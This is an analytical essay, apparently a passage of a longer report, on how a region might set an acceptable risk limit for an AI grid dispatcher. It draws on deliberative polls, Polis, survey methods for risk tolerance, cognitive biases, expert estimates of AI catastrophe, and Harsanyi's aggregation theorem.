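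| View before the three days | Resume afterwards | Halt afterwards | Undecided afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resume | 198 | 8 | 3 | 209 |
| Halt | 3 | 147 | 3 | 153 |
| Undecided | 64 | 36 | 9 | 109 |

Only 11 of the 471 people switched sides. Among participants who had a view, about 59% wanted to resume construction both before and after the meeting. The three days mostly helped undecided people make up their minds, and they divided much as everyone else did. The month of reading may have changed more minds, since the "before" survey came after it, on the first day of the meeting. In *Why deliberative polling?*, Fishkin had recommended interviewing a control group at the same time. The study had none, so it can't rule out other causes, though outside events are unlikely to have settled so many minds in three days.

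Deliberation can also reduce support for a technology. In Japan's 2012 deliberative poll on nuclear power, held a year after the Fukushima disaster, 32.6% of the 285 participants initially supported giving up nuclear power, according to PA Times' *Energy Solutions*. Matsui (2020) reports that this support then rose significantly. Views can also move much further than they did over Shin-Kori. In a Korean deliberative poll on electoral reform with 469 participants, support for electing more members of parliament by proportional representation rose from 27% to 70%, according to Stanford CDDRL's *National Deliberative Poll® in South Korea Shows Wide Support for Electoral Reform*. Most people have never had to take a side on how much blackout risk is acceptable, so their views on it will probably move more like views on electoral reform than views on nuclear power.

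### Deliberations about AI

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has used the same method for AI. In October 2023 it worked with Meta on a forum about the principles that should guide chatbots, with 1,545 participants (Stanford CDDRL, *Science and Technology*). Unlike the Korean study, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) compares participants' ratings before and after deliberation with those of a control group. In October 2025 the lab asked 202 people across the United States and another 52 in Colorado about proposals in Colorado's AI law (*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). A month later, a forum for several companies brought together 503 people in India and the United States. Its guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them (Meta, *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*).

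These forums show that ordinary people will spend time on detailed questions about AI. But discussing how a chatbot should behave is much easier than choosing between a risk of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A region that wants a risk limit from its residents would have to add a stage where they practise using probabilities.

### Software that looks for common ground

When a population is too large to meet face to face, such as two million residents, an online tool called Polis can let thousands of them write short statements and vote on each other's, with no option to reply. Polis groups people who vote similarly, then looks for statements that have high agreement in every group. One of its measures scores a statement by multiplying together each group's rate of agreement with it.

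Suppose 80% of the grid's residents care mainly about bills and 20% care mainly about safety. In the first group, 90% agree with the statement "Setting B is acceptable", compared with 30% in the second. For "Setting B is acceptable if ventilator patients get backup batteries", the figures are 78% and 75%. The first statement has slightly more support overall, 78% to 77%, but the second scores much higher on Polis's measure, 0.59 to 0.27.

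In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to have about 1,000 Americans draft principles for an AI model. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting principles, about half of which overlapped with its own. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* cites the exercise as a good example of public input. Public input can shape a real system, although these participants voted without the briefing or discussion that a deliberative poll provides.

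The "Habermas Machine", which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, uses a language model as a mediator. Each member of a small group writes an opinion. The model drafts several statements for the group, predicts how each member would rank them, and uses a voting rule to pick a winner. The members criticise that statement, and the model revises it. In experiments with British participants on issues such as immigration and the minimum wage, people preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional.

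*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* discusses whether such tools could ease a known trade-off between broad participation, meaningful discussion and political equality. When the goal is to set a risk limit, the statements they produce may be too vague. Everyone on the grid could endorse "Blackouts should be very rare" without giving the engineers a number, so the organisers would have to ask the software for statements that contain one. They would also need someone to check the software for bias. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern this kind of deliberation.

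### Objections and the evidence for them

Opposition politicians in South Korea called the process a waste of money. The three-month halt cost the builder about 100 billion won ($88 million), roughly 6% of what it had already spent on the reactors. Most of that cost came from stopping a project halfway, which deliberating before construction would have avoided. On the grid, running setting A instead of B during a three-month deliberation would cost £7.5m in lost savings. That is affordable for a power system, but not for every minor software update.

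A few hundred people are enough to answer a question with two options. In a random sample of 471, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points, and the Korean majority led by 19 points. With 100 people the margin is about 10 points, and with the 52 people from Colorado it is nearly 14. Small samples are a bigger problem for the groups within them. Almost 4 million people live within 30 km of the Shin-Kori site, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017). A proportional share of the 471 seats would have given them only about 35. Anti-nuclear groups asked for extra weight for these residents and for young people, and the organisers refused. *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) found that living near a plant made no difference to participants' choices. This evidence is weak because it comes from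 a short conference paper by researchers at a nuclear-industry graduate school and rests on few such residents.

Control by the organiser is harder to dismiss. Huang, Chen and Park (2021), in *Democratic innovations as a party tool*, argue that the government kept the agenda narrow by asking about two reactors instead of nuclear power as a whole, and set the timetable to suit its own energy plan. Some of their evidence comes from interviews with anti-nuclear campaigners, who had lost the vote. Critics on the other side complained that halting construction first had pressured participants to reject the reactors. Participants went against President Moon's known wishes, so the government clearly did not control the result. But it had chosen what to ask them, and the result gave Moon a way out of a campaign promise.

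The organisers took some useful precautions. Both sides could strike candidates from the list for the nine-member committee that ran the process, and a university institute oversaw the committee's work. A region could go further and hire an independent body to run the whole deliberation, as *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* envisages.

Discussion might also drive people further apart. The Korean figures give little sign of this, because the balance between the camps stayed the same, but they don't measure how strongly people held their views. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that support for a position during discussion predicted how the group's opinion would shift. This link was stronger when speakers justified their statements well, but not when they introduced new arguments. This suggests that people respond to good reasons rather than merely follow the crowd, although a correlation can't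 prove it.

A deliberation also depends on whether those in power are willing to act on it. *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that approaches based on random selection have failed to deliver in practice, and cites President Macron's efforts in France. The Korean record is mixed. Moon let the reactors go ahead, and one of them now has an operating licence. But 53.2% of the participants had also wanted South Korea to reduce its use of nuclear power, and the next president scrapped the phase-out in 2022, as World Nuclear News' *Operating permit issued for South Korea's Saeul 3* notes. A gatekeeper would apply the residents' limit to every plan automatically, but only until someone with authority changed the specification.

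### What discussion and formulas can each do

Discussion can improve the options. The Korean participants, whose choice was between resuming and halting, also asked the government to strengthen nuclear safety, invest in renewable energy and deal with spent fuel. Residents served by the grid might suggest backup batteries for ventilator patients, which could make setting B acceptable to people who would otherwise insist on A. Applying a formula to votes on A, B and C can't produce that idea or reveal that residents misunderstood the question.

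A formula is better at treating everyone's answers alike, because the same answers give the same result however eloquent or stubborn the people who gave them are. Anyone can check the calculation. A formula can process two million replies as easily as 100, and it can be rerun when battery prices fall. Mathematicians can also prove in advance what it guarantees, for example that nobody gains by lying about their preferences.

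Every deliberation that ends in a vote still needs a formula for combining the votes. In South Korea a simple majority was enough, because there were only two options. Suppose instead that there are three, and that 40 of 100 residents on the grid's panel choose setting C, 35 choose A and 25 choose B. C has the most votes. But if A's supporters prefer B to C, and C's supporters prefer B to A, then B would beat C by 60 to 40 and A by 65 to 35 in head-to-head votes, even though it came last.

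## Asking people how much risk they accept

A vote on settings A, B and C shows which one people prefer, but not how much risk they would accept if savings changed or engineers added a fourth setting. Learning that requires asking people about the risk itself. For AI in emergency response or hospital triage, *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds no accident record that could be used to derive an acceptable failure rate, and calls for structured public deliberation to set the rate.

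### Six ways to ask

Researchers use six main question formats, and each yields a different kind of answer.

| Format | What the person does | What the answer yields |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | Names the highest chance of harm they would accept | A limit, ready to use |
| Familiar risk | Says whether AI should be as safe as, say, flying | A rough level, in another activity's units |
| Standard gamble | Chooses between a sure outcome and a gamble whose odds the interviewer varies | How bad the harm is compared with the benefit |
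| Willingness to pay | Names the most they would pay for a lower risk | The value of the reduction in money |
| Choice experiment | Chooses repeatedly between options that differ in both risk and benefit | A rate of exchange between risk and benefit |
| Accept or reject | Says yes or no to one concrete proposal | Approval or refusal at one level |

Suppose the whole saving from AI dispatch went to the region's two million residents in equal shares. Setting A would then save each of them £5 a year, B £20 and C £30. A question that asks for a maximum probability could read:

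> AI dispatch would take £20 a year off your bill. What is the highest yearly chance of a major blackout that you would accept in return? 1 in ______

A choice experiment would put a series of questions like this one, with different figures each time:

> Which would you choose?
> Option 1: £20 a year off your bill, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major blackout each year.
> Option 2: £30 a year off your bill, and a 1 in 100 chance of a major blackout each year.

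An accept-or-reject question would describe one plan:

> The operator proposes to use setting B for the next five years. You would save £20 a year, and the chance of a major blackout would be 1 in 1,000 each year. Do you accept this proposal?

The first question is the hardest to answer, because the resident has to come up with a number without a reference point. The last is the easiest, but a resident who says "yes" to 1 in 1,000 might also have accepted 1 in 200. Follow-up questions based on earlier answers can narrow down the highest risk the resident would accept.

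Analysts of choice experiments usually assume that each option has a value V = a × saving − b × risk, and that the chance of choosing option 1 over option 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(V₁ − V₂)). They find the a and b that best fit the answers. Suppose the result is a = 0.1 per pound and b = 0.3 for each 1 in 1,000 of yearly risk. Residents would want £3 for each additional 1 in 1,000. Moving from B to C adds 9 in 1,000, for which they would want £27, but it saves them only £10. The model predicts that 85% would choose B over C.

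In a standard gamble, a resident might choose between a guarantee of no saving and no blackout, and a gamble that has probability p of a blackout and otherwise saves the resident £20. The interviewer varies p until the resident finds the two options equally good. If that happens when p is 1 in 500, expected utility theory implies that the blackout is 499 times as bad as the £20 is good, so avoiding it is worth about £10,000 to this resident. Across two million people, that comes to £20 billion, or 20,000 of the units in which Joan and Imran valued a blackout. Someone who valued a blackout at 20,000 units would choose B.

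Willingness to pay gives such a value directly, but it is hard to apply to large risks. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones notes that US policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's yearly output per head. People may well pay $100 to avoid a risk of 1 in 100,000, but most of them don't have $100,000 to spend on a risk a thousand times larger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses no survey and instead calculates what probability of catastrophe a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster growth. This method requires economists to assume the values that a survey would try to measure.

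Many surveys ask about benefits and risks separately. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed Americans about highly advanced AI, majorities judged its benefits a good reason to develop it and its risks a good reason not to. Those two answers are not enough to derive a risk limit, because they don't show how much risk people would accept for a given benefit.

### What Australians said about catastrophic risk

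*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports results from the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), which questioned 933 Australians in 2025. It found that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if that cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would accept a delay of 50 years. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life.

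Self-interest doesn't easily explain that refusal. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a person with 40 years left to live would lose an average of 0.4 years from a 1% risk and gain 20 years. Those who refused may have been considering other people and future generations, or may not have believed in the benefits. Some may reject any such bargain on principle. The refusal also doesn't establish how much risk a person would accept, since someone who refuses 1% might accept 1 in 1,000 or nothing above one in a billion.

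SARA's best-known result, reported by Noetel, is that 94% of respondents expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is 1 in 30 million per flight and about 150 people die each year. He writes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier by expert forecasters' estimates and 30,000 times riskier by AI experts' estimates.

Noetel's article doesn't show the calculation, but it compares the risk from AI to five crashes of a Dreamliner, a large passenger jet, every day. With about 330 people on each plane, that makes 600,000 deaths a year, or 4,000 times 150. The forecasts probably come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Skilled forecasters there put the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.13%, and the chance that it would cause extinction at 0.38%. Multiplying these chances by 800 million and 8 billion deaths,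 and spreading the total over 75 years, gives about 630,000 deaths a year. The same sum with the AI experts' forecasts, 12% and 3%, gives 4.5 million a year, which is 30,000 times aviation's toll. (Adding the two forecasts counts extinction partly twice, but this changes little.)

If this reconstruction is right, the figure of 4,000 compares average yearly deaths worldwide. It doesn't compare a risk per flight with a risk by 2100, which would be meaningless without knowing how often people fly. Comparing yearly deaths is legitimate, but it makes aviation look safer than it is for people who fly, because the average person flies only about once every two years. A toll of 600,000 a year would give each person a yearly risk of about 1 in 13,000. Someone who takes ten flights a year has a 1 in 3 million yearly risk of dying in a crash. For that person, AI would be about 225 times riskier than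 flying, rather than 4,000 times.

Aviation's 150 deaths come from accident records, while AI's 600,000 come from forecasts of an event that may never happen, and the forecasters' and AI experts' estimates differ more than sevenfold. Such estimates also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 without additional safeguards, but a catastrophe in that study could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms.

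A gap of 225 times would still be enormous, so Noetel's broad conclusion holds if the forecasts are anywhere near right. The 94% figure is weaker evidence of what limit people would accept, because respondents could ask for aviation's level of safety without giving anything up. The question about a delay is more informative because it included a tradeoff.

### Other polls that offer a trade

Americans are more divided when making AI safer could mean losing national advantage. A poll for Politico in September 2026 found that 43% would let the United States fall behind other countries in AI if that made the systems safer, while 37% would take the risk to lead. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported these figures in *民調：大多數美國人認為人工智能毀滅人類的風險真實存在* (2026). Answers are more lopsided when the question doesn't mention a tradeoff. In the same month, 86% of Americans supported independent safety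 standards for AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The answers a survey offers also affect its results. SARA's question about regulation had no middle answer, and 74% of respondents said they worried more about too little regulation than too much. Some of them would probably have chosen a middle answer if there had been one.

People also judge each use of AI separately. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) cites earlier research in which the public thought that letting AI decide legal cases carried high risk and little benefit. A risk limit for AI in a power grid therefore can't simply come from a survey about AI in general.

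### How the answers go wrong

People find it hard to tell small probabilities apart. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman described a chemical plant to several groups and told each group a different probability of a deadly accident. People who read 1 in 100,000 judged the plant to be about as risky as people who read 1 in 10 million did. A resident who names 1 in 1,000 on the grid might therefore as easily have named 1 in 10,000.

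The size of the harm can have just as little effect. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If people answer questions about blackouts the same way, residents may set almost the same limit for accidents that kill 500 people as for accidents that kill 50. Those limits would look like a flat F-N line, though nobody had intended them as a judgment about large disasters. A similar effect could explain SARA's answers on delay, where a majority still supported a wait five times as long.

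The wording of a question can reverse people's choices. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the programme with a certain outcome was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same average result. When it was described as leaving 400 people to die, 22% chose it. On the grid, a "99.9% chance of a year without a major blackout" describes setting B as accurately as "a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major blackout", and will probably win it more support.

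The cause of a failure also affects how people judge it. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that looks for people near railway tracks. On average, they gave it 95 points when it performed perfectly, 66 when it missed people who were hard to see, and 54 when it missed people who seemed easy to see. These ratings measured performance rather than acceptable risk, but residents may also tolerate a blackout in a record storm more readily than one on a calm afternoon. If a question gives only the probability of a blackout, each resident has to imagine the cause.

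Irrelevant numbers can pull people's answers towards them, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, the 20% of students with the lowest digits offered $16 on average, and the 20% with the highest offered $56. Surveys can introduce anchors unintentionally, for instance through the ranges offered as answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists such ranges as one possible reason why its audience put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 50%, when the median AI researcher had said 5% in an open-ended survey. But the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, so the ranges may have contributed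 little.

Some people refuse to trade safety for other benefits. They may regard safety as a right, or object to the question. A refusal can be a genuine limit, like the hospital manager's refusal of anything riskier than 1 in 1,000, and deleting it as a "protest answer" would bias the results towards people who accept risk. But *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) found that people often gave up a value they had called untradeable once the probability or amount of harm was small enough. A resident who rejects "any risk of a deadly blackout" already lives with that risk under human dispatch, and an interviewer can point this out before recording the answer.

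### The same question on another day

People may change even a careful answer when they are asked the same question again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as expected years of life gained from the transplant, dependents and time on the waiting list. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, six questions appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order the second time.

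Three of those six questions were easy, and nearly everyone agreed on them. Participants gave their own most common answer to these at least 99% of the time. On the three controversial questions, they did so 86% to 88% of the time, where the lowest possible score is 50%. At these average rates, two answers from the same person to the same controversial question would conflict about one time in five. Only 5 of the 52 people in the analysis were consistent on all six questions.

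Carelessness doesn't seem to be the reason. Participants took longer when they departed from their usual answer, by about 4.6 seconds on average for one of the questions. Their answers were also less stable when the two patients scored nearly the same on the weights implied by their other answers.

Boerstler and colleagues then trained a separate statistical model on each session. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 73% for models of two different people. Part of the disagreement comes from the modelling, because models of an imaginary participant who always followed the same rule agreed only 89% of the time. Still, a model built from one session captures preferences that are less stable than most designers of such systems assume.

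Kidney allocation involves no probabilities, so these figures may not apply exactly to the grid. But the choice between settings A and B will be close for many residents, and people in the kidney studies changed their minds most when the choice was close.

### Remedies and how well they work

Comparisons help people understand small probabilities. When Kunreuther and colleagues described the chemical plant alongside detailed scenarios of car accidents with known risks, people did distinguish between its different accident rates. A risk ladder shows such comparisons in a picture, placing familiar risks on a scale where each step is usually ten times the last. Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001), in *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, tested visual aids in a survey about safer cars. Willingness to pay rose with the size of the risk reduction among people who saw a ladder with tenfold steps or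 a large field of dots, but hardly did among people who saw no picture.

Ladders also introduce bias. In *High Risk or Low*, Sandman, Weinstein and Miller (1994) found that people considered the same risk more threatening when it was shown higher on a ladder. A region could vary the ladder, the wording and any example figures between residents, then check whether their limits differ. This would show how large the bias is, though it wouldn't remove it from anyone's answer. If residents who saw "1 in 100" as an example chose limits ten times higher than those who saw "1 in 10,000", the organisers would know not to rely on the average.

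Consistency checks catch misunderstandings. A resident who accepts a 1 in 100 chance of a blackout for £20 but rejects 1 in 1,000 for the same £20 has probably misread the numbers, and an interviewer can ask again. Boerstler and colleagues included patients whose lives a transplant would shorten, and discarded any session in which a participant gave one of them the kidney. Strict checks can exclude people who struggle with numbers, and a public decision should include them. Consistent answers can also be arbitrary. Ariely and colleagues found that people whose first price depended on a random number still gave sensible relative prices, such as more for a better bottle of wine than for an ordinary one, so they would have passed a consistency check.

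Repeating a question reduces the error from random changes of mind. Suppose 70% of residents lean towards accepting setting B, and everyone gives their usual answer 86% of the time. A single survey would then find about 64% support, because more people would switch from "yes" to "no" than the other way, and B would fail if the rule required a two-thirds majority. If each resident answered three separate times and their majority answer counted, measured support would be about 68%, and B would pass. Repetition doesn't correct a bias that affects all three answers alike, such as one caused by a misleading frame.

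Some people still give vague answers, but methods such as minimax regret can use these without treating them as precise. Programs that choose each question based on previous answers can also save effort, but *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that their success depends on the modelling assumptions and on how much people's answers vary.

### Learning risk attitudes for AI agents

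Developers of AI agents, which take actions for a user with little supervision, face a smaller version of the same problem. An agent that books a restaurant or invests savings has to take risks, and its user may be bolder or more cautious than average. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) suggest that an agent can be seen as a proxy, which copies its user's risk attitude, or as an off-the-shelf tool, whose developer sets or tightly limits its risk attitude. A grid dispatcher is closer to the tool, because it serves two million people who disagree, and copying any one person's risk attitude would be unfair to the others.

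To build a proxy, developers have to learn the user's attitude to risk. They can ask how willing the user is to take risks in general, offer hypothetical bets, or watch what the user actually does. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that hypothetical choices predict actual choices poorly, and that different methods of offering bets give inconsistent results for the same person. Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002) gives one reason why hypothetical choices predict poorly. Multiplying real payments by 20 made participants clearly more cautious, but multiplying imaginary payments by 20 didn't. Residents who choose between imaginary blackouts may therefore seem more willing to take risks than they would be if the blackouts were real.

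A different weakness of general self-reports is that they can describe a person fairly and still be no guide to the blackout risk that person would accept. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) compared 39 measures of risk-taking in 1,507 people. Self-reports agreed fairly well with one another and stayed stable over six months. Choices in laboratory tasks were neither consistent with one another nor stable, and they were only weakly related to the self-reports. One likely explanation is that someone who calls herself a risk-taker is summarising years of experience and comparing herself with people she knows, while a single choice depends much more on the stakes, what she can afford, and how she approaches the task that day. For example, a mountaineer can sensibly insure her house, and a cautious man may take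 a dangerous job because he needs the wages.

People seem to convey their preferences better by making the relevant kind of choice than by describing what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 Americans choose between 13 pairs of lotteries with real money at stake, then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. An agent given the 13 choices correctly predicted 74% of the person's later choices, compared with 71% for an agent given only the instructions. Two choices were enough for an agent to predict as well as it did from the written instructions. The gap disappeared when an AI wrote the instructions, so the difficulty was that people had trouble putting their preferences into words.

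The three-point advantage is an average, and about a quarter of participants did better with written instructions. When Ellis and Huang asked participants which agent should act for them, they picked the more accurate one about as often as they would have by chance. A region should therefore be wary of letting each resident choose a question format. The lotteries also paid out small sums within minutes, whereas no organiser can carry out a resident's choices about blackouts.

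A program that learns from choices also needs the right theory of how people choose. Most such programs assume that people maximize expected utility. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this assumption with cumulative prospect theory, in which people give too much weight to rare bad events and feel losses more strongly than gains. In preliminary experiments on robots that move among people, the program based on prospect theory learned the preferences of risk-sensitive users much better.

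By Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, a typical person treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss like a 1 in 120 chance, and 1 in 100 like 1 in 25. Joan, who values a grid blackout at −1,000 units, would choose setting C if she maximized expected utility. With these weights, C is worth about 20 units to her and B about 32, so she chooses B. A program based on expected utility would infer from this choice that she values the blackout at worse than −2,200, more than twice her real figure. Someone also has to decide whether the specification should follow Joan's choice or correct for her overweighting of small probabilities.

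Language models are an imperfect substitute for asking people. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) presents a method for matching a model's risk behaviour to a user's profile, including age, gender and education, but two people with the same profile can want different limits. Without such adjustment, models also vary far less than people do. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), the models' attitudes fell in a narrow band near the human average, while people's ranged from extreme caution to great boldness. A region that surveyed a thousand simulated residents would probably find a consensus on the grid that its real residents don't share.

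## Separating disagreement about likelihood from disagreement about acceptability

A resident who calls setting C too risky may think a blackout is more likely than the engineers estimate, or she may accept their figure of 1 in 100 a year but find that risk unacceptable. Storm data or an independent audit could settle the first disagreement, while the second calls for a safer setting or better terms for accepting the risk.

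Imran, who values a major blackout at −10,000 units, rejects C although he believes the engineers. Suppose another resident, Leila, values the blackout at −1,000, as Joan does, but thinks its yearly chance under C is 1 in 20. For her, C is worth 60 − 50 = 10 units and B is worth 39, so she rejects C too. A vote on the three settings would not distinguish Leila from Imran. But if an audit convinced Leila that the chance was 1 in 100, she would switch to C, while Imran would still reject it.

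### Asking two questions instead of one

An interviewer can separate the two complaints by asking what a resident believes, and then asking her to set that belief aside:

> 1. What do you think the yearly chance of a major blackout would be under setting C?
> 2. If an independent check showed that the chance was exactly 1 in 100, would you accept setting C for £30 a year off your bill?

The interviewer then repeats the second question with other probabilities. Leila would prefer C to B at 1 in 100 but not at 1 in 20, and her answer would change at about 1 in 48. SARA's question to Australians about delaying AI also supplied the probabilities.

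Some people will ignore the probability they are asked to suppose and answer from their own beliefs, so the interviewer should also ask what probability they had in mind. Beliefs and preferences also tend to go together. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts what they believed about AI's dangers and, separately, when people should build AI that is better at science than the best human scientists. Experts who wanted such AI built soon averaged 3.4 on a five-point scale of agreement that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, while those who wanted it never built averaged 1.8. The experts' beliefs may have shaped their preferences, or the reverse. Asking whether they would accept such AI if the risk were one in a billion would help, because an expert who still objected would have a reason other than the probability.

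People can also find a risk worth acting on without thinking it likely. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) says he doesn't know how worried he ought to be, but he joined the advisory panel of an AI safety institute because the stakes are so high. By his calculation, lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average.

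### How far expert estimates differ

Experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their answers ranged from 0% to 100%, with a mean of 16.2% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

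Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives more recent estimates from a survey of AI experts in May and June 2026. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the full study behind MIT's ranking of 24 AI risks, also gives more recent estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects personal estimates by current and former researchers at leading AI companies.

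| Who | Event | Period and conditions | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | Median 5%; middle 90% of answers from 0% to 70% |
| Forecasting Research's experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | Median 2% |
| The same experts | The same event | By 2100, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | Median 10% |
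| Saeri and colleagues' experts | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm from dangerous AI capabilities | By late 2030, without new safeguards | Mean 21.5% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | Within a decade | Above 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Extinction | No date | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

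Some of this variation comes from the questions, which differ in the event, the deadline and the conditions. But the researchers in 2023 all answered the same question, and their estimates still covered nearly the whole scale. If a specification allowed a 1% risk of extinction, some of them would approve a system that others would reject, even if they all agreed on that limit.

Journalist Amanda Shendruk objects to using such figures at all. In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), she argues that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific but has no data behind it. The criticism has some merit, because nobody can check an extinction forecast against past extinctions by AI, but it applies equally to a confident 0%. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of expert belief. They use 10% to compare risks and do not present it as a limit on what is acceptable.

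Experts are also unsure of their own answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes roughly half of the total variance in forecasts of AI's progress and effects to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Better communication could reduce the disagreement, but not necessarily the uncertainty.

Asking AI models instead of people would hide the disagreement, as it would hide differences in risk attitude. When Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 question, the middle 90% gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. He thinks their answers probably reflect an average of what people have written.

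### What agreement on probabilities makes possible

If people agree on the probabilities, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi narrows down how a group can combine its members' preferences. Harsanyi proved it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Suppose that every member maximises expected utility, that the group does so too, and that they all use the same probabilities. Suppose also that the group respects unanimity, so that it is indifferent between two options when every member is, and prefers an option when every member does. Then the group's utility for any outcome x is a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

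u₀(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

Here u₀ is the group's utility, uᵢ is member i's utility and wᵢ is that member's weight. (Adding a constant would change no decision.)

In the proof, the group must be indifferent between two lotteries if each member's expected utility is the same under both, so the group's expected utility can depend only on the members' expected utilities. If a coin toss decides between any two lotteries, each member's expected utility is the average of that member's expected utilities under the two, and the group's is averaged in the same way. Other probabilities give the corresponding weighted averages. The group's expected utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, plus a constant, because no other function behaves this way for every mixture.

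Joan's expected utilities for settings A, B and C are 9.9, 39 and 50, and Imran's are 9, 30 and −40. With equal weights, the totals are 18.9, 69 and 10, so the group chooses B. It would choose C only if Joan's weight were more than about 6.4 times Imran's.

The theorem doesn't set the weights, and a group can't infer them from people's choices. If Joan multiplied all her utilities by ten, she would make exactly the same choices, but adding everyone's utilities with equal weight would lead the group to choose C. The group could rescale everyone's utilities to run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, as *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) does. On the grid, the worst outcome is a blackout under setting A and the best is a year without one under setting C. Joan's utilities span 1,050 units between these and Imran's span 10,050, so after rescaling, each of Joan's original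 units counts nearly ten times as much as one of his, and the group chooses C. This rule puts both people on the same scale, but it gives Imran's objection less weight because he finds a blackout so terrible.

The hospital manager with a fixed limit falls outside the theorem, because she doesn't maximise expected utility.

### False agreement

Harsanyi's result does not hold when people disagree about probabilities as well as outcomes. Suppose two regions are considering sharing an AI dispatcher, and nobody knows which region it will favour in a shortage. The favoured region will gain 1 unit and the other will lose 3. Each region believes it has a 90% chance of being favoured, so each expects to gain 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6 units, and both vote for the deal.

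Yet the regions' payoffs add up to −2 in both states, so the total expected payoff is −2 under any shared belief. If state one has probability p, the first region's expected payoff is 4p − 3 and the second's is 1 − 4p. The first expects to gain only if p is above 75%, and the second only if p is below 25%. At even odds, each expects to lose one unit.

A group must reject this deal if it gives the regions equal weight, whatever it believes about p, or if it thinks the two states equally likely, whatever weights it uses. It can follow the unanimous vote only by siding with one region on both the probabilities and the weights.

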